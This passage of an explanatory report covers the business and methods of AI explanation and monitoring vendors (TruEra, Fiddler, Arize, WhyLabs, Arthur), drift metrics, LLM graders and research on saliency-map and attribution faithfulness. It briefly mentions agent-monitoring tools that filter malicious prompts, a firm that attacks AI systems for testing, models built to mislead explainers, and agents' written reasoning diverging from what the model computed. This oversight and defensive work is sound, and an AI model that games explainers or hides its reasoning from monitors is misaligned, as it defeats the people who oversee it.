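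Unlike Shapley values or integrated gradients, these influences need not add up to the output. Leino and colleagues defended this choice by distinguishing the output's sensitivity to a unit from the unit's share of the output. A lender could use the method to rank reasons by sensitivity, but not to say how much of an applicant's shortfall each one explained. The method also relies on gradients, so it does not work on boosted trees. It resembled the current work of mechanistic interpretability startups more than anything a credit department needed in 2018.

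### TruLens and the grading of answers

TruEra built this research into TruLens, a free library for examining neural networks. It later reused the name for a tool that evaluates applications built on language models, and then added a commercial version.

Many such applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a company's documents for relevant passages and a language model uses them to write an answer. TruEra promoted three checks that it called the RAG Triad, in which TruLens grades whether the retrieved passage is relevant to the question, whether the passage supports the answer, and whether the answer addresses the question.

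Suppose a shopper asks how long she has to return a coat. If the software retrieves the delivery policy, the passage gets a low grade for relevance and the developer knows to fix the search. If it retrieves the return policy, which allows 30 days, but the model writes 60 days, the answer gets a low grade for support. An answer based on an outdated policy could pass all three checks and still be wrong.

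Usually another language model assigns the grades, which costs money and introduces its own errors. TruEra's founders wrote that they had found ways to keep the cost down by using smaller models. Snowflake, the data company that bought TruEra's platform, tested its own Arctic model on a single data set and reported that the model was about as accurate as other leading models of the time at judging whether a text supported an answer.

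The grades can show a developer which step of an application failed, but not why the language model wrote 60 when the passage it was given had 30. TruEra's earlier method was meant to answer that kind of question for images by finding the network units responsible.

### Why the products changed

Free software may have contributed to the shift to monitoring. The shap library had been available since 2017, and in 2019 Microsoft and IBM released free toolkits, InterpretML and AI Explainability 360. Google and Amazon then built attribution into their cloud services, where customers pay for the computing time. Vanian noted that IBM, Microsoft and Google sold tools similar to Fiddler's, had been selling AI services for longer and had more customers.

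These free tools made the calculation itself hard to sell, as they did for Zest AI, but companies still needed someone to run it on every model, store the results and show them to people who could act on them. Gade's customers had been doing this work themselves and wanted to stop, so the free tools probably pushed Fiddler towards selling a system that did it for them. Investors still funded Fiddler, which raised $10.2 million two years after the shap library appeared and $32 million after Google and Amazon had entered the market.

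The shortage of regulated buyers seems a better explanation for the move to monitoring. Gade told Turck that financial services was Fiddler's largest customer segment. TruEra named eight customers when it sold its platform, and four were banks or insurers (Standard Chartered, Union Bank, KBC and Zurich Insurance). The others included the publisher HarperCollins and the data-centre company Equinix, which don't have to send adverse action notices. Fiddler's investors included Lockheed Martin and Amazon's Alexa Fund, and neither Lockheed Martin nor Amazon is a lender. A vendor could offer monitoring to all of these companies.

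Monitoring also gives a customer more reason to keep paying. A bank validates a model before launch and again when it changes, but it has to watch the model for as long as it is in use. Many of Fiddler's customers had at most a few tens of models and expected to have hundreds. The pandemic may have helped too. Gade used it as his example of drift, since people who applied for loans after losing their jobs were unlike those in the training data. Neither company appears to have published sales figures for each product, which would show how much these causes mattered.

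Fiddler was already selling performance management in June 2021, 17 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the rise of language models cannot explain its first change of product. Language models probably do explain what both companies did afterwards, because attribution is much less useful for a chatbot than for a credit model.

A credit model might take 50 named input variables and produce a single score, whereas a language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a 2,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer, attributing every answer token to every prompt token produces 600,000 numbers. Software can add these up by sentence or document, which may help a developer see which passage the model relied on. Choosing a baseline is also harder than for a loan application, because deleting a word from a question can change its meaning or leave nonsense. A list of influential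 words also gives a developer little help in judging whether an answer is true.

### The sale to Snowflake

On 22 May 2024 Snowflake announced an agreement to acquire TruEra's platform. It wanted software to evaluate and monitor both language-model applications and conventional models. In its quarterly results, Snowflake (2024) described the deal more narrowly, as a purchase of certain technology assets and the hiring of key employees. All three founders joined Snowflake, and Futu, an investor news service, reported that about 35 people would move.

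Snowflake did not disclose the terms, as VentureBeat noted, but the price was probably modest. In the same financial year, Snowflake paid $106.8 million for the data company Datavolo and a total of $19.2 million for two companies it did not name. If TruEra was one of those two, its platform sold for less than $20 million.

### CrowdStrike's agreement to buy Fiddler

Fiddler stayed independent longer and changed its product again. After selling observability for language models, it raised $30 million for what it called a "control plane" for AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. This brought its total funding to at least $75 million.

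In November 2026 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode, a startup that tests AI systems by attacking them. CrowdStrike did not give a price, but *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode, mostly in cash.

Both deals should close in CrowdStrike's fourth financial quarter. The third quarter ended on 31 October, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), so the fourth runs until the end of January 2027. CrowdStrike does not appear to have announced by early December that it had completed the Fiddler purchase.

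CrowdStrike plans to sell Fiddler's software as Falcon Observe. According to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026), developers use the software before launching an agent to look for problems such as leaks of training data, and to compare combinations of models and settings. If an agent breaks a rule, they can trace its steps to find the one that went wrong. Once the agent is in use, a set of Fiddler's own models, called Centor, filters malicious prompts and blocks harmful output. Fiddler says this adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request.

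George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, called Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent" and said that "the model did it" would not satisfy a regulator or a board. Gade had heard much the same complaint at Facebook. But a record of an agent's steps differs from an attribution. It can show that an agent read a certain file and then sent an email, and it can include the reasoning the agent wrote down, which may not match what the underlying model computed.

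### What is left of feature attribution

Neither Otto nor Deutscher mentions feature attribution among the things CrowdStrike is buying. Fiddler may still offer it to banks that use conventional models, but it evidently isn't why CrowdStrike, a security company, is paying a reported $400 million.

At Snowflake, attribution remains a minor function of a much larger product. In its announcement, Snowflake promised to find the root causes of problems in conventional models, and welcomed TruEra's staff for their expertise in explainability as well as monitoring. Snowflake's customers can now compute Shapley values for models in its registry, using the free shap library.

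## Arize, WhyLabs and Arthur: monitoring as the main product

Arthur, WhyLabs and Arize started with monitoring, whereas Fiddler and TruEra started with explanation and moved into monitoring later. Monitoring is mostly counting, but it is hard to do for hundreds of input variables every day without sending the model's owner too many false alarms.

### From a log to an alert

Monitoring software first logs each prediction with its input variables, output, time and an identifier that lets the customer find the case again. WhyLabs stored only statistical profiles of the data, which record roughly how many different values each variable took and how they were spread. Its free program, whylogs, created these profiles on the customer's own machines. Andy Dang, a co-founder, says in BigDATAwire's *WhyLabs Goes In Search of AI Observability* (2022) that he finds it "wrong" for a monitoring company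 to keep a copy of the data itself. A bank would probably agree, but storing only profiles limits later analysis. If whylogs profiled card utilisation for all applicants together, nobody can split the result by state afterwards.

Next, the software compares recent cases with data from a reference period, often the model's training data. Some checks cover only the data's format. One WhyLabs customer's system stopped working because a supplier had switched from five-digit to nine-digit zip codes, a change that a digit count would have caught at once.

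Other changes are a matter of degree, and the software needs a way to measure them. Credit analysts have long used the population stability index (PSI). They sort the cases into bands and compare each band's share in the two periods:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of cases in band i during the reference period and aᵢ is its recent share. Suppose that a lender sorts applicants by card utilisation, and the shares move from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30:

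| Card utilisation | Reference share | Recent share | Difference | Logarithm of the ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.063 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another. The high band contributes almost twice as much as the low band because ten percentage points is a larger change relative to 20% than to 50%. By convention, analysts start to worry at 0.1 and treat anything above about 0.25 as serious. The software therefore sends this lender no alert, even though its riskiest band has 50% more applicants.

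The 0.1 level does not adjust for the number of cases. When nothing has changed and the reference period is large, chance alone gives an average PSI of about (number of bands − 1) / (number of recent cases). A small lender that uses ten bands and receives 90 applications a day would therefore average 0.1 on ordinary days. A lender with 9,000 applications a day would average 0.001, so a PSI of 0.06 would be a real change even though it is below 0.1. Sensible thresholds depend on the customer, and setting hundreds of them by hand is tedious. WhyLabs sold "recipes", ready-made sets of monitors for common uses, and sent alerts to programs such as PagerDuty, which notify the engineer on duty.

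### Finding the group and waiting for the outcome

After an alert, the engineer breaks the change down by group. This can be worth doing even without an alert, because an average can hide a large shift in one group. In the example, three-quarters of the applicants might come from regions where the shares are still 50/30/20, while the shares in the last region have moved to 10/30/60. The overall shares are then 40/30/30, with a PSI of 0.06, but the PSI for the last region alone is 1.08, more than four times the level that analysts consider serious.

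The population stability index (PSI) doesn't measure whether the model is wrong. Suppose that 2% of borrowers in the low-risk band default, 5% in the medium band and 12% in the high band, and that the model predicts these rates correctly. If the shares of borrowers in the three bands move from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, the PSI rises, but the model is still accurate because it predicts the resulting increase in the expected default rate from 4.9% to 5.9%. If the shares instead stay at 50/30/20 but a recession pushes defaults in the high band from 12% to 20%, the PSI is zero even though the true default rate is 6.5% and the model still predicts 4.9%.

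The index also doesn't show what caused a change. An advertising campaign, a rise in the cost of living or a change in how a credit bureau reports card limits could each lead to more applicants with high utilisation.

The customer has to match logged predictions with what happened later to learn whether the model is wrong. An advertiser can do this within minutes, but a lender has to wait to see which borrowers default, and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Monitoring therefore shows a model's errors most clearly for businesses, such as advertisers, that have no legal duty to explain their decisions.

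### Arthur adds explanations

Arthur launched in 2019 to help companies check that their models stayed accurate, and later added explanations and tools against bias, according to TechCrunch. Fiddler developed in the opposite order.

Adam Wenchel, a co-founder of Arthur, said the company had developed ways to adjust a model's outputs automatically until they met whatever fairness constraint the customer chose. If the software changes an applicant's score after the model produces it, an attribution of the original score no longer accounts for the decision, and a lender would have to explain the adjustment too.

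Arthur raised $42 million in 2022, which Wenchel called the largest round ever for a company that monitors machine-learning models. It had 55 employees, up from 17 at its previous round, and its recurring revenue had grown by an average of 58% over the previous four quarters. Even so, Wenchel had to meet a dozen investors to get several offers, whereas in 2020 investors had been calling him.

### Traces and graders

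ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 gave monitoring companies a new kind of model to watch. Software can still sort customers' questions by topic and compute a PSI on the topics' shares, which might reveal that people have started asking a shop's chatbot about refunds instead of deliveries. But counting cannot establish whether a language model's written answers are any good. Dynatrace (2026), a Boston company that monitors ordinary software, told investors in August that AI systems "can operate perfectly and still produce incorrect results".

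The vendors responded with two techniques. One is the trace, a record of every step an application takes to handle a request. For an AI agent, it includes the user's instruction, each prompt sent to the language model, each reply, and each call to an outside tool with its result. According to CRN's *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*, Arize's commercial product, AX, uses traces to show how an agent carried out a task and where delays or errors occurred.

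Suppose a travel company's AI agent moves a customer's flight to the wrong day. The trace shows that the booking system returned the date as 03/04, meaning 3 April, and that the agent then asked the airline for 4 March. The developer fixes the problem by changing the booking system to write out the month. The trace doesn't show why the model read the date in the American order, but the developer doesn't need to know that to fix the problem.

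The other technique, which TruLens also uses, is to have a second language model grade the answers against written criteria. This model can grade far more answers than people could read, so a company can track from day to day how often its own model hallucinates, or makes up statements.

That rate depends on the grader's own mistakes. If p is the true share of bad answers, s is the share of bad answers that the grader catches and f is the share of good answers that it wrongly fails, the reported rate is

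r = s·p + f·(1 − p)

If 5% of answers are bad, a grader that catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly fails 5% of good ones will fail 9.25% of all answers, and more than half of those will be fine. If the share of bad answers doubles to 10%, the failure rate rises only to 13.5%, an increase of less than half. The company can estimate the true share of bad answers, p, with p = (r − f) / (s − f), where r is the grader's failure rate, s is the share of bad answers it catches and f is the share of good answers it wrongly fails. But people must first mark a sample of answers to measure s and f. They must do this again when the questions change, because a grader that does well on refunds may do badly on medical advice. NAND Research's *Dynatrace Arize Acquisition* (2026) similarly points out that Arize's evaluations must work across many industries, although good grading depends on criteria written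 for each one.

In *Observability shifts as AI agents reshape operations* (Weston, 2026), Arize co-founder Aparna Dhinakaran says that evaluation is no longer only a matter of right and wrong, and that measuring the quality of a response is a fundamentally different problem. A grader can apply a standard such as politeness or completeness, but the customer can check its scores only against other opinions, because no later event will show whether they were right, as repayment does for a prediction about a loan.

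Neither technique needs access to the language model's internals. The customer's own application can record the prompts, replies and tool calls that pass through it. This matters commercially because most companies rent a language model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which returns text but not activations. Arize can monitor an application built on any of these models, and can keep doing so if the customer switches to another. A vendor that explains a model from its activations needs either a model with public weights or the developer's cooperation.

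### WhyLabs closes and Seldon finds a buyer

WhyLabs, founded in 2019, came out of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Its investors included Jeff Bezos's investment firm and Andrew Ng's AI Fund. They valued it at $37 million in 2021, when it raised $10 million. By March 2022 it had raised $14 million, and people were downloading whylogs about 10,000 times a month. Some of the users Dang named, such as Yahoo Japan and Stitch Fix, took only the free component. In 2024 the company launched a version of its platform that monitors the security of generative AI applications in real time, GeekWire reports.

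WhyLabs nevertheless announced that it was discontinuing operations, and it released its platform as open-source software. An EU register of acquisitions by large technology companies lists a deal between WhyLabs and Apple dated 24 January 2025. Apple obtained the right to hire certain WhyLabs employees and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property, according to GeekWire, and all four founders went to work at Apple. Apple probably wanted the engineers, since a company that planned to sell monitoring would have wanted exclusive rights to the code.

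TrueFoundry, which sells infrastructure for running AI, bought Seldon, a London company best known for software that deploys models, in June 2026. TrueFoundry (2026) presented the purchase as a way for Seldon's customers to move to AI agents on their existing systems.

### What Dynatrace paid for Arize

Jason Lopatecki and Dhinakaran founded Arize in 2020. In 2023 it released Phoenix, a free tool for tracing and evaluating AI applications. NAND Research says Phoenix has passed two million downloads a month, and Dhinakaran says more than 4,000 companies use it. Arize raised $70 million in February 2025, within weeks of Apple's deal with WhyLabs, so it could afford to wait for companies to start using agents.

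On 13 August 2026, Dynatrace agreed to buy Arize for $915 million (Dynatrace, 2026). About $815 million was cash, and the rest was shares for Arize employees who joined Dynatrace. Daws (2026), in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*, reported the completion on 2 October.

Arize had never published its revenue, but Dynatrace later gave investors enough information to estimate it. Dynatrace expected Arize to add about $25 million of annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of current subscriptions, when the deal closed, and $40 million by the end of Dynatrace's financial year in March 2027 (Wallace, 2026, *Dynatrace (NYSE:DT) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.05 EPS*). The $40 million figure fits Dynatrace's earlier forecast that the deal would add about two percentage points to its ARR growth, since its own ARR was $2,136 million in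 June (Dynatrace, *Investor Relations*).

Dynatrace paid an estimated $37 for each dollar of Arize's recurring revenue at closing, or about $23 for each dollar expected by March. If the employees' shares count as future pay rather than part of the price, the first figure falls to about $33. The estimate assumes that Dynatrace counts Arize's subscriptions the way Arize did, which is not certain.

All of these figures are high because Dynatrace was paying for growth it hoped to see later. On the day of the results, the stock market valued Dynatrace itself at $13.8 billion, or about $6.50 for each dollar of its ARR. Arize also loses money. Dynatrace expects the purchase to lower its operating margin for the year by about 1.75 percentage points, or about $40 million on revenue of roughly $2.3 billion, although it will own Arize for only half of that year.

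### Why monitoring fetched more than explanation

No sale shows what explanation alone is worth. Fiddler and TruEra were both selling monitoring by the time buyers approached them, and Zest AI sells its explanations with a lending model. Monitoring didn't guarantee a good price either, as WhyLabs's investors found. Still, a company that only computed Shapley values would probably not have sold for $915 million.

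The number of potential customers is probably the main attraction of monitoring, and it seems to have drawn Fiddler too. Any company that gives an AI agent access to its bookings or bank account has reason to check what the agent does. Dynatrace said in August that more than 1,000 of its customers were monitoring AI applications in use, up from about 850 a quarter earlier. It expects the market for such monitoring to exceed $10 billion by 2030, although it sells monitoring itself and so has an interest in a high forecast.

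Dynatrace's pricing also favours monitoring. Customers pay by usage, and AI applications generate far more data to record than ordinary software does. A reason code for a refused loan, by contrast, takes a fraction of a second to compute and leaves little to store. By November, customers focused on AI were consuming at more than twice the rate of others, Wallace reports. They may simply be larger or growing faster, so AI may not have caused the difference, but their higher usage shows why Dynatrace wanted more of them.

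Customers can often see the savings, too. Dynatrace told investors about an insurer that used its software to find an outdated model version that was adding unnecessary costs. A large bank used it to control spending and to keep a record from each prompt through to its response, partly to reduce its audit risk. The bank shared some concerns with buyers of explanation software, and addressed them by recording what the model did.

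Vendors of attribution had to compete with the free shap library, which came from university researchers. Arize, by contrast, released its own free tool, Phoenix, and developers who started with it could become customers when they needed a managed service. Dynatrace, which sells mostly to large companies through its sales staff, gave Arize's standing among developers as one of its reasons for buying the company. WhyLabs also had a free tool, but the company had much less money than Arize and gave up just before demand grew rapidly.

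Finally, Arize had a kind of buyer that explanation vendors lacked: large companies that already monitored their customers' software. Dynatrace could already tell customers whether an application was running. Its chief executive, Rick McConnell, told an investor conference that he also wanted to tell them whether the answers were right, according to Constellation Research's *Dynatrace acquires Arize, accelerates AI observability efforts* (2026). Dynatrace's competitors want to do the same. Datadog, which had invested in Arize's last funding round, has built its own monitoring for language models, and so have Splunk and New Relic. This competition raises the price of a specialist while the large companies still need the technology. Once they all include it in their platforms, an independent monitoring company may struggle to charge for traces, as Fiddler did with attributions.

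## Saliency maps and the tests of whether explanations follow the model

An explanation can look sensible and still have little to do with the model it describes. The best-known test for this problem came from work on image classifiers. Software explaining these classifiers shows its attributions as a saliency map, a heat map over the picture marking the pixels that mattered most.

### Making and selling the maps

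The simplest saliency map uses gradients. A classifier gives each possible label a score, and the software computes how fast the score for "daisy", for example, changes as each pixel changes slightly. The result is often speckled, so researchers developed methods that give cleaner pictures:

- SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages their maps.
- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients do something similar, usually with a black image as the baseline.
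- Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network from the score to the pixels and discards negative gradients on the way.
- GradCAM measures the influence of the network's last convolutional layer, which has already combined pixels into larger patterns, so its maps are coarse. Guided GradCAM multiplies them by the guided backpropagation map to restore the detail.

Google's cloud service offers saliency maps to customers who run their own image models. In an example from Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, a customer's model labels a photograph as a daisy, and the software returns the label with an overlay showing the areas that contributed most to it. The customer can choose integrated gradients or XRAI, which uses integrated gradients to score whole regions of the picture.

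Integrated gradients multiply by the difference between a pixel's value and its baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero attribution, even if the dark centre of a flower determined the label. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* suggests using a black and a white baseline together, and warns that attributions may change significantly with the baseline.

DarwinAI brought explainable AI to factories. SiliconANGLE's *Apple quietly acquired AI-powered quality assurance startup DarwinAI* (2024) reports that four University of Waterloo researchers founded the company in 2017 and that it raised more than $15 million from Honeywell and other investors to find faults in printed circuit boards. Silicon Republic's *Apple has acquired AI start-up DarwinAI and hired some staff* (2024) lists Lockheed Martin, BMW, Audi and Intel among the users of its "explainable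 AI" platform. Apple bought the company in early 2024 and hired dozens of its employees, according to unnamed sources in Fortune (2024). Silicon Republic expected the deal to make Apple's manufacturing more efficient and its models smaller and faster, neither of which depends on explanations. A wrong explanation does less harm in a factory than in a refusal letter, because an inspector can check the circuit board directly.

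### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A program that only traces edges draws much the same outline of a bird as a saliency map does, without using a model. People find the saliency map convincing because they expect the bird to matter. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether any saliency methods also produce maps that don't depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. By the end all the learned weights were gone, so a map that still looked the same could not have depended on what the network had learned.

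"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested saliency methods on Inception v3, a standard network for photographs, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed when the networks' layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers were random.

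With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights, and the ranking of pixels by attribution size stayed similar. But when the researchers included the sign of each attribution, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once.

A saliency map can highlight the same pixels even after a model's weights are randomised. Suppose a model adds up weighted pixels, and its input is a black image, with a value of 0, except for a white stroke covering two pixels with a value of 1. If the trained weights for those two pixels are 3 and −2, integrated gradients from a black baseline give 3 and −2 on the stroke. With random weights of −1 and 2, they give −1 and 2. Both maps are 0 everywhere else. If the software colours pixels by the size of their values and ignores the signs, the stroke stands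 out both times and the sign changes are not visible.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures. The networks memorised the shuffled labels with more than 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. The digit was also clear in the integrated-gradients maps, and the researchers warned that an analyst could mistake these maps for real explanations.

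Later reviewers have scored the methods slightly differently. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two full passes, while the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also counts SmoothGrad as a pass, although SmoothGrad's map decays into a noisy outline of edges. The textbook treats the test as a minimum that any method should meet. Passing isn't enough to show that a method works, since a program that drew a new random pattern every time would also pass.

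Some methods have also passed a harder test. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) studies maps made by learning which parts of a picture to hide. These maps changed when the researchers randomised the model's weights. The researchers then deleted the highlighted pixels from the training pictures and trained new classifiers on the altered pictures, and accuracy fell steeply. Researchers still use the randomisation test on newer kinds of network, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

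Most of the researchers who devised the test worked at Google, but Google's advice to customers still relies partly on how the pictures look. Google Cloud's Japanese guide to setting up the overlays, *特徴ベースの可視化設定を構成する*, recommends XRAI for natural images and mentions that its positive regions relate to the shape of a dog's face, which an edge detector would also find.

The randomisation results matter little for credit vendors because nobody judges a list of reasons by its visual outline. Lenders use the signs of the attributions to drop variables that helped the applicant, and those signs did change when the model was randomised.

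### When methods disagree

Lenders and other companies often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The data scientists minded when methods named different top variables, ranked them differently or disagreed about direction, but not when they gave different numbers, which most considered impossible to compare. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

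The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They applied them to a neural network that predicted defendants' risk of reoffending from seven variables. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the variables were negatively correlated for some defendants, meaning that variables near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more on German loan applications, which had 20 variables, and more still on news articles, where most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

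Much of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things, so conflicting rankings can both be correct. In an invented example, a model adds 3 points of risk for each missed payment and 1 point for each recent enquiry. An applicant has one missed payment and six enquiries, and the baseline has none of either. The gradient ranks missed payments first, by 3 to 1, because one more missed payment would add more risk than one more enquiry. Integrated gradients and SHAP rank enquiries first, by 6 to 3, because enquiries account for more of this applicant's risk.

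On a model like this, SmoothGrad gives the same result as the plain gradient, and gradient × input gives the same result as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Krishna and colleagues found the same two pairs in their data on defendants, where the methods within each pair agreed strongly with each other and disagreed strongly with those in the other pair.

A lender can therefore remove much of the disagreement by deciding exactly what it wants to explain. If it wants to divide the gap between the applicant and a barely approved borrower, it can rule out gradients and SmoothGrad, which are unavailable for boosted trees in any case. Fixing the baseline removes more of the disagreement, since Sudjianto and Burakov found that changing the comparison group alone can change the leading reason. The remaining disagreement comes from joint effects, which Shapley values and integrated gradients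 can treat differently even with the same baseline.

In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP most often, in two-thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient × input least often, in 7%. They said that one method had better theory or was more recent, that its explanation matched their intuition, or that SHAP and LIME were the usual tools for tabular data. Relying on intuition is risky because an explanation that surprises the user may be the one that exposes a fault in the model.

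The study's most quoted figure, that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements arbitrarily or not at all, comes from the answers of 14 people who said they had encountered the problem at work. Seven had a personal rule, such as using a favourite method; five had no answer; and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

Researchers at the monitoring company Arthur tried to change the model instead. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training, so that a developer can decide how much disagreement to accept. A bank that does this may face fewer difficult questions from its validators, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. A developer can also build a model that misleads explainers such as LIME and SHAP, according to research that Krishna and colleagues cite.

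### A proof about small changes

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on what SHAP or integrated gradients can reveal about the effect of slightly changing one input variable while the others stay fixed. A user might want to know whether raising the variable would raise the output, or change it at all.

The theorem has three conditions:

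- The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up to the whole difference from the baseline, as Shapley values do. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, each variable gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model.
- The baseline includes cases outside the small range of values that the user is asking about.
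- The user knows only that the model belongs to a flexible class, one that can take almost any shape outside that range. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat guessing. A rule that detects each real effect at least 80% of the time will also raise a false alarm about 80% of the time or more on some models with no effect.

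One variable is enough to show why. Suppose that the baseline is a card utilisation of 20% and the applicant's is 60%. With a single variable, completeness fixes the attribution as the difference between the two predicted risks. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Risk at 20% | Risk at 50% | Risk at 60% | Risk at 70% | Attribution | If utilisation falls slightly from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
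| A | 10% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 20 points | Risk falls |
| B | 10% | 35% | 30% | 25% | 20 points | Risk rises |
| C | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20 points | No change |
| D | 30% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 0 points | Risk falls |

Models A, B and C have the same attribution, but the applicant would need different advice under each. Models A and D treat everyone between 50% and 70% identically, yet D's attribution is zero. A user could easily take that to mean that the model ignores utilisation.

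The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues checked by training ten neural networks on each of eight public data sets: five tables, including one of credit applications, and three image collections. They found the true answer for each variable by rerunning the model with values up to a tenth of the variable's range above and below the original, then compared it with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

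The researchers suspect that tables are easier because the models that networks learn from them can be quite simple, and all the methods get the direction right on a linear model. Tables also have far fewer inputs. Part of the difficulty with images comes from treating each pixel as a variable. In the tests by Krishna and colleagues, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, while the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP, which divided the same pictures into regions, reached 0.90. A credit model's inputs are already meaningful, and a lender can often say in advance whether each should raise or lower the score.

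Because of that last advantage, the theorem applies less strongly to credit. A constraint that higher utilisation can never lower the risk rules out models B and D. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) proves a general version for Shapley values with a single baseline case. If switching a variable from its baseline value to its actual one never lowers the output, whatever the values of the other variables, its share cannot be negative. The paper mostly concerns financial text, but it gives the example of a credit score that should fall as past-due payments rise. Equifax's constrained network has this protection, unlike an unconstrained model. But model C satisfies the constraint, so even Equifax's customers cannot tell from an attribution whether a small reduction in utilisation would help. The theorem as written does not cover boosted trees, which produce steps rather than slopes, but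 the table would work just as well with steps.

The theorem is less damaging to adverse action notices than it sounds. A notice explains why the applicant scored worse than some comparison group, which is exactly what the 20 points measure. But the theorem is a problem for a lender or vendor that presents the same list as advice.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of a change by running the model with that change. Their formula for the number of runs needed to detect whether an input matters assumes that the output cannot change faster than the input. For one variable, five runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in the input could move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. For ten variables changing together, the number rises to about 20,000. A lender checking one piece of advice at a time would therefore need very little computing.

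### Retraining the same credit model

An explanation may be faithful to a model that would have come out differently with another random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) used data on 30,000 credit-card accounts in Taiwan to train 100 boosted-tree models with the same settings but different seeds. The models predicted default about equally well. For each model, the researchers added up the sizes of each variable's SHAP values across all accounts and ranked the 79 variables by their totals.

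The rankings were very similar, with a Kendall's W of 0.9775 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The credit limit came first in 96 models, and a two-month payment delay in the latest month came second in 93. Ranks in the middle of the list varied more. One variable, which recorded whether the customer had carried over a balance in August, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

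A W of 0.9775 is close to the maximum of 1, but with 79 variables it still allows a typical difference of about five places between two models' ranks for the same variable. Variables that almost never matter also raise W. The researchers had split each month's repayment record into a separate yes-or-no variable for every length of delay, and some of these applied to only a handful of accounts. An eight-month delay in April, which applied to two accounts, came last in all 100 models.

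The study is directly relevant to credit vendors, but it measured how variables rank across all customers, not the reasons for any one refusal. A customer's own top four variables could be more or less stable than the overall list. Lin and Wang conclude that a highly ranked variable whose rank is unstable may be unsuitable for an adverse action notice. A lender could not safely follow that advice, because Regulation B does not let it omit a principal reason, and the reasons must fit the model that made the decision. If the lender retrains the model and a similar applicant gets different reasons, both notices may be accurate.

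*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some instability is unavoidable when variables overlap. Two measures of late payment may carry almost the same information, so one trained model relies more on the first and an equally good model relies more on the second. A ranking of the two measures must therefore change between the models or be wrong about one of them. The only alternative is to leave the measures unranked. Grouping them under one heading, as Nair and colleagues recommended for other reasons, does this, since the notice then lists "late payments" whichever measure the model used.

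### Three tests, three winners

A lender might hope to settle such questions by measuring faithfulness and choosing the explanation with the best result. Shanklin and colleagues showed that three established measures can each prefer a different explanation of the same output. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no inputs and a score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The researchers compared three sets of attributions, and took the two highest-ranked inputs in each as the stated reasons:

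| Attributions | Top two inputs | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Score lost when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

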